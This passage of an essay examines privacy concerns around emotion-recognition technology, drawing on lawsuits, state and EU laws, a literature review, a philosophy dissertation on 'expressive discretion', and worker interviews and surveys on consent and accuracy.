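Whether the representation could identify a speaker is a question in these lawsuits that would also matter for emotion recognition, although the lawsuits are not about that technology. Yelovets lists it alongside who controlled the data, where the conduct took place, and which event triggered the company's duties.

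A program that stores only the average pitch and loudness of a call probably holds no voiceprint, since many people share similar values. The representation in a system built on a large speech encoder is more likely to count as a voiceprint. If a court decided that the law covers only representations used for identification, most emotion systems would be exempt. If the ability to identify someone were enough, companies might need written releases from callers in Illinois whose emotions they analyse. The experiments on leakage would then be evidence in court, and a defendant could be asked to show what its representations reveal.

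Yelovets also warns that companies may reuse voice recordings for AI development years later, and advises them to track each recording from collection to deletion. After a leak, people can change their passwords but not their voices.

Two newer state laws deal with emotion directly. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions or mental states. The EU does nearly the reverse, banning emotion recognition at work but making an exception for medicine. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, by contrast requires operators to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts in what users express and referring those users to crisis services. Its definition of emotion recognition also includes text, so it covers typed messages that the EU's definition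 leaves out.

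## Is the emotion itself private information?

Most of the experiments described so far try to hide the speaker's gender, age or identity but allow a system to reveal the emotion. A defence that hid those traits perfectly would still let a manager see which employees had sounded miserable all week. Whether the defence had succeeded would depend on whether the employees had a right to keep their misery private.

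### What the technical papers set out to protect

Chowdhary and colleagues searched computing databases for papers from 2019 to 2024 that proposed technical remedies for privacy problems in emotion recognition, whether from speech, faces, brain activity or other signals. Of the 62 papers they kept, 39 described the input data as sensitive, but only six considered the nature of the inferred emotion. Four of those six called the emotion personal or private, and one of the four pointed out that people working from home may not want their employer to know how they feel.

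These counts show only what researchers chose to write about. Someone developing a way to hide gender has little reason to discuss whether anger is private, so omitting the subject doesn't mean they consider emotions harmless. The remedies are stronger evidence that researchers rarely treat emotions as something to protect, since only two of the 62 papers tried to stop software from recognising them.

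Chowdhary and colleagues also argue that researchers reduce privacy to data security. Twenty-one of the papers treated the problem as a risk of leaks that securing the data would solve. A call centre could meet this standard by encrypting every recording and showing each agent's emotion scores only to that agent's manager, but the manager would still learn what the agent wanted to hide. Thirteen papers treated privacy as an obstacle, because people who care about it supply less training data.

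Chowdhary and colleagues prefer the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting. A patient who tells a doctor about depression may expect the doctor to tell a specialist, but not the patient's employer, even if the message is sent securely.

Chowdhary and colleagues recommend that developers talk to the people their systems will analyse, which only one of the 62 papers did through a user study. They also recommend that developers question whether inferring emotions does any good, let people choose which data a system collects, and consider declining to build emotion recognition or working on ways to block it. They still see a use for security tools but doubt that technical measures alone can solve the problem. If a developer declines to build the software, however, an employer can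 buy it from a vendor who never considered privacy.

### Why a perfectly accurate system could still do harm

In *Emotional privacy*, a philosophy dissertation from Leiden University, Prégent (2026) asks what would be wrong with emotion recognition if it always worked. Prégent sets aside bias and unreliability, so any remaining objection cannot be about mistakes.

People cannot fully control what they show, and their friends notice when they blush or sigh. Prégent considers this a normal and necessary part of social life, and therefore not a violation of privacy. People can still normally manage how easily others read them. They can hide a feeling, show it only to some people, or adopt the manner that a job calls for. Prégent calls this ability expressive discretion and argues that people have a moral right to it. A system violates that right when it makes trying to manage one's expressions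 pointless, which is different from someone trying to look calm and failing.

In one of Prégent's invented cases, Marie, a senior surgeon in a bitter custody dispute, arrives at work composed and glad to think about something else. The hospital's monitor displays "Not emotionally ready to proceed" in front of her colleagues, locks her authority to sign orders and prompts a well-being interview. The reading is correct, but it brings her divorce into a workplace she had kept it out of, and her colleagues now take her calm for an act. In another case, a minister apologises on television for a killing while viewers' phones show a score of 10% for her remorse. Prégent argues that such an apology can serve its purpose even when the speaker feels little personal remorse, because it acknowledges a loss and helps to calm public anger, but the score would stop it from working.

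The philosopher Jesper Ryberg objects to similar arguments about security cameras by asking why a camera would violate anyone's privacy if a person watching the street from a window does not. Prégent replies that gradual improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became smartphones. A colleague who notices a frown may misread it, ask about it or politely ignore it, and the person frowning can respond, but none of this is possible with a system that is always right and always running.

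The reply is persuasive about that imagined system, but Prégent assumes by definition that the system counts as a different practice. Prégent doesn't identify where the new practice begins, so the argument doesn't establish whether a mediocre program that scores a sample of calls also counts as one.

It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from inferring the emotion and how much from showing it to others. Prégent suggests replacing the hospital's public alert with a private check. If only Marie saw the warning, she would still appear calm to her colleagues, as she intended. But Prégent also holds that the harm begins as soon as the system is running, even if nobody looks at its output. Interviews with workers who believe software is monitoring them give a better reason to take that claim seriously.

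### What workers and patients say

*Reshaping Privacy Norms in the Age of Emotion AI* (Roemmich, 2025) reports interviews with 15 workers. The study recruited them by asking about employer monitoring in general, to avoid attracting only people already worried about emotion software. Six said their employer used a tool that inferred their inner states. Most of the others did not know whether theirs did, and discussed scenarios based on the monitoring they had experienced.

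Several workers compared their emotions to medical information and said that employers pay for work and have no business knowing how people feel. One teacher did not want her employer to know even that she was happy.

Sociologists use the term "emotional labour" for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. The interviews suggest that emotion recognition enforces this labour, and that workers also perform it to protect themselves. A customer service agent described prompts telling her to smile more when the software found her not perky enough. Software analysed a teacher's voice and face during remote lessons, and she learned to lower her tone and control her expression to hide from her employer that she disagreed with a lesson plan. These workers changed their behaviour because of what they thought the software could detect, and would have done so even if nobody had read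 its reports.

A healthcare aide told Roemmich about a colleague whose monitored conversations with patients showed negative emotions. When the employer raised this, the colleague felt forced to explain that she was pregnant, and she eventually left the job. The emotion label led her to reveal the pregnancy, although no classifier had inferred it.

Fifteen interviews can show that such things happen but not how often, and the pregnancy story is second-hand. The study also relied on workers' accounts of what the software did.

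Roemmich and colleagues surveyed 300 US adults who matched the population by race, sex and age, and another 385 who were from ethnic or gender minorities or had experience of mental illness. Participants rated their comfort, from 0 to 100, with scenarios in which an employer or healthcare provider used a computer program to detect their emotions. The scenarios covered 14 purposes and two kinds of input (speech or text, and images or video). Comfort averaged about 32.5 at work and 50 in healthcare, with almost no difference between the two groups of participants.

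The table shows how much some of the purposes raised or lowered comfort in the representative group, compared with using the results to gain data-driven insight into people's well-being. Differences of less than about two points could be due to chance.

| Purpose | At work | In healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a risk of harm to others | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Detecting a risk of self-harm | +3.2 | −0.3 |
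| Diagnosing neurological disorders early | +0.6 | +2.2 |
| Inferring an individual's mental health | −3.5 | −5.5 |
| Automated therapy | +1.7 | −7.9 |

Comfort varied more with trust than with purpose. In the representative group, each extra point of trust in an employer's handling of sensitive information, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with 0.54 more points of comfort. A 20-point difference in trust therefore corresponded to a difference of about 11 points in comfort, slightly more than the gap between the most and least acceptable purposes at work. This correlation does not show that an employer could make people comfortable by earning their trust.

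Respondents in the representative group also rated emotional information held by a healthcare provider as more sensitive than health information, biometric data, political opinions, religious beliefs and union membership, all of which can have special protection under the GDPR. They considered emotional information less sensitive when an employer held it, yet they were much less comfortable with employers inferring it than with healthcare providers doing so. Knowing that emotional information is sensitive is therefore not enough to decide who should have access to it. People tell their doctors sensitive things because their doctors need to know them, which fits Nissenbaum's theory better than it fits a simple list of private facts.

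### The case for allowing it

Chowdhary and colleagues list supporters' claims that emotion recognition could reduce psychological distress, improve road safety, help students and make workers more productive. Some of Roemmich's respondents saw possible benefits for themselves. One with obsessive-compulsive disorder thought a program might detect a relapse early enough for them to act. Another, who had struggled for years to get a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, thought the technology would have helped greatly. Some patients whose doctors had ignored or disbelieved them hoped that software would back up what they said.

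Workers in the survey found detecting a risk to others the most acceptable purpose for emotion recognition at work. A supervisor at a production plant with dangerous machinery told Roemmich that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents, though she worried that the software would misread her naturally stern face. The safety argument is weaker for anger, since an irritated operator is usually less dangerous than a tired one. The EU's AI Act, as the Commission interprets it, does not count fatigue as an emotion, so an employer could try to prevent such accidents without using emotion recognition.

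Prégent also accepts that some uses may be justified. Residents of a dementia care home who can no longer say they are in pain or afraid might get help sooner if a system detected their distress. The right is meant to protect people's ability to express themselves, and these residents have already lost much of it.

This shows only that people want the benefits, not that the software delivers them. The survey may also have made the technology look better than it is, because scenarios about safety or support imply that the system works. Even so, about a third of respondents saw no benefit in the workplace.

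People differed widely in their typical comfort, even after allowing for everything else in the model. The standard deviation was about 20 points at work and 25 in healthcare, so roughly one person in three was at least that far above or below what their background and beliefs would predict. A rule based on the average would therefore deny some people something they would accept.

Consent could solve this problem by letting each person decide, but whether it is enough depends on what happens to people who refuse and on whether anyone can explain what people are agreeing to. Latif and colleagues, whom Chowdhary and colleagues cite, argue that developers can reduce the privacy concerns through consent, transparency, ethical data sharing and giving people ownership of their data. People already choose to tell therapists and friends how they feel, and it would be odd to deny them the same choice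 about a mood-tracking app.

### Consent to an employer or insurer

Only one of the six interviewed workers who knew of emotion software at their job said the employer had asked for consent. He worked in a call centre that analysed webcam recordings, and he called signing an "all-in-or-nothing" choice because staff had to agree if they wanted to keep their jobs. A colleague who did not sign had to leave. One survey respondent called consent from employees "largely illusory". Average comfort in the survey was only about 32.5, even though the scenarios included the consent and data-handling terms typical of workplaces.

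Telling workers about the system does not remove the pressure either. The teacher who controlled her expression did so because she knew about the software. Telling Budapest Bank's customers would have been a clear improvement, because they could not object to an analysis they knew nothing about. But notice gives people a choice only if they can do something other than change how they behave for the software.

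An insurer can pressure people to accept emotion monitoring without threatening anyone. Suppose 900 of an insurer's 1,000 customers each cost it $1,000 a year, and the 100 with depression each cost $3,000, for an average of $1,200. Where the law allows it, the insurer offers a discount to anyone who lets software monitor their voice. If half the healthy customers accept and none of the depressed ones do, those who refused cost $1,364 on average. The insurer then has a reason to charge them more, which persuades more healthy customers to accept and raises the average cost of those who still refuse. Eventually, refusing marks a customer as probably ill, so depressed customers lose their privacy even though everyone was free to refuse.

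Some of Roemmich's respondents feared a more direct version, in which insurers or providers use emotion data to label patients "high risk", deny treatment or drop them. Although the respondents weren't reporting things that had happened, their fears help to explain why someone might agree to mood tracking by a therapist but refuse if the insurer could see the results.

### Consent to the unknown

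Consent also has to be informed. A caller who agrees to emotion analysis is unlikely to know that the model's representation can reveal gender or help to identify the speaker, or that a later model may infer an illness from the same recording. The company may not know this either. The company can make consent more meaningful by analysing the voice on the caller's device, keeping only the emotion label and deleting everything else, because it could then at least describe what the caller is agreeing to.

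The label can still reveal something unexpected, as it did for the pregnant healthcare worker. Prégent makes a related point about Marie, who might agree to be monitored as a surgeon. Her custody dispute affects her mood at work, so the system cannot analyse her only as a surgeon, and agreeing to monitoring in one role means agreeing to it in all of them.

Prégent distinguishes agreeing to reveal a particular feeling on a particular occasion from agreeing to give up all control over which emotions one shows. Consent may be enough where emotional expression is a minor part of the activity, such as a short airport security check for travellers who agree in exchange for faster screening. Consent alone cannot be enough in friendship or professional life, because these depend on people managing what they show, so one person's loss of control also affects others.

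This test gives an awkward result for therapy. A patient's consent would not be enough, because few activities depend more on what people choose to show and when. Yet a patient who asks for mood tracking, can stop it at any time and shares the results only with a therapist has a much better claim to have consented than an employee or an insurance customer. Prégent could still allow the tracking if its benefits outweighed the harm, but then someone other than the patient would decide. How much people lose by refusing seems a better guide to whether consent is enough than how central emotion is to the activity. The traveller's consent may count for less by that standard if those who refuse face long queues.

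### If the labels are unreliable

The most common criticism of emotion recognition is that it does not work. This seems to undermine the privacy objection, because software that cannot tell what someone feels cannot expose their feelings.

The two complaints concern different harms. Exposure means that someone learns a true thing about a person who wanted to keep it private, while misdescription means that someone believes a false thing about them. If a program labels 100 people as angry and is right about 60 of them, it exposes up to 60 people and misdescribes 40. A program that was right about 95 would expose up to 95 and misdescribe five. Greater accuracy reduces misdescription but increases exposure, so a developer cannot answer both complaints with a better model. Roemmich likewise concludes that more accurate systems might reduce the damage to workers' reputations but could make surveillance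 worse.

The two programs can still differ in how much harm they do. An employer who disciplines a worker for anger she never felt clearly treats her unjustly, while exposing a person's anger may do little damage if the listener already heard it on the phone.

Some harms of emotion recognition do not depend on its accuracy. A program that assigned labels at random would reveal nobody's feelings, but it would still put the word "angry" in someone's file. Employees who believed it worked would still watch their tone, and the company would still hold their recordings. Of these harms, only the recordings threaten privacy in the ordinary sense of revealing something true.

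Real systems fall between these extremes. Their labels carry some information, but mostly about how a person sounded. An employee who successfully sounds cheerful will probably get a cheerful label. Workers therefore keep some of the discretion that Prégent fears they will lose, but they have to act constantly to keep it.

A manager may learn who is persistently unhappy even from unreliable emotion labels, because random errors tend to cancel out over hundreds of calls. Consistent errors remain, so if the software labels a naturally flat voice as sad, more calls will only make the manager more confident in the wrong conclusion.

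An emotion label can expose a person's feelings while misleading others about the person. An insurance claims adjuster told Roemmich that his feelings at work might come from bad news about a relative or the cancellation of a favourite television character. Software could correctly detect that he was upset, and his employer could wrongly conclude that he disliked his job.

Getting someone's emotion wrong can also expose their private feelings. An employee whose record wrongly shows anger may want to correct it, but the most convincing way is to explain how she really felt and why.
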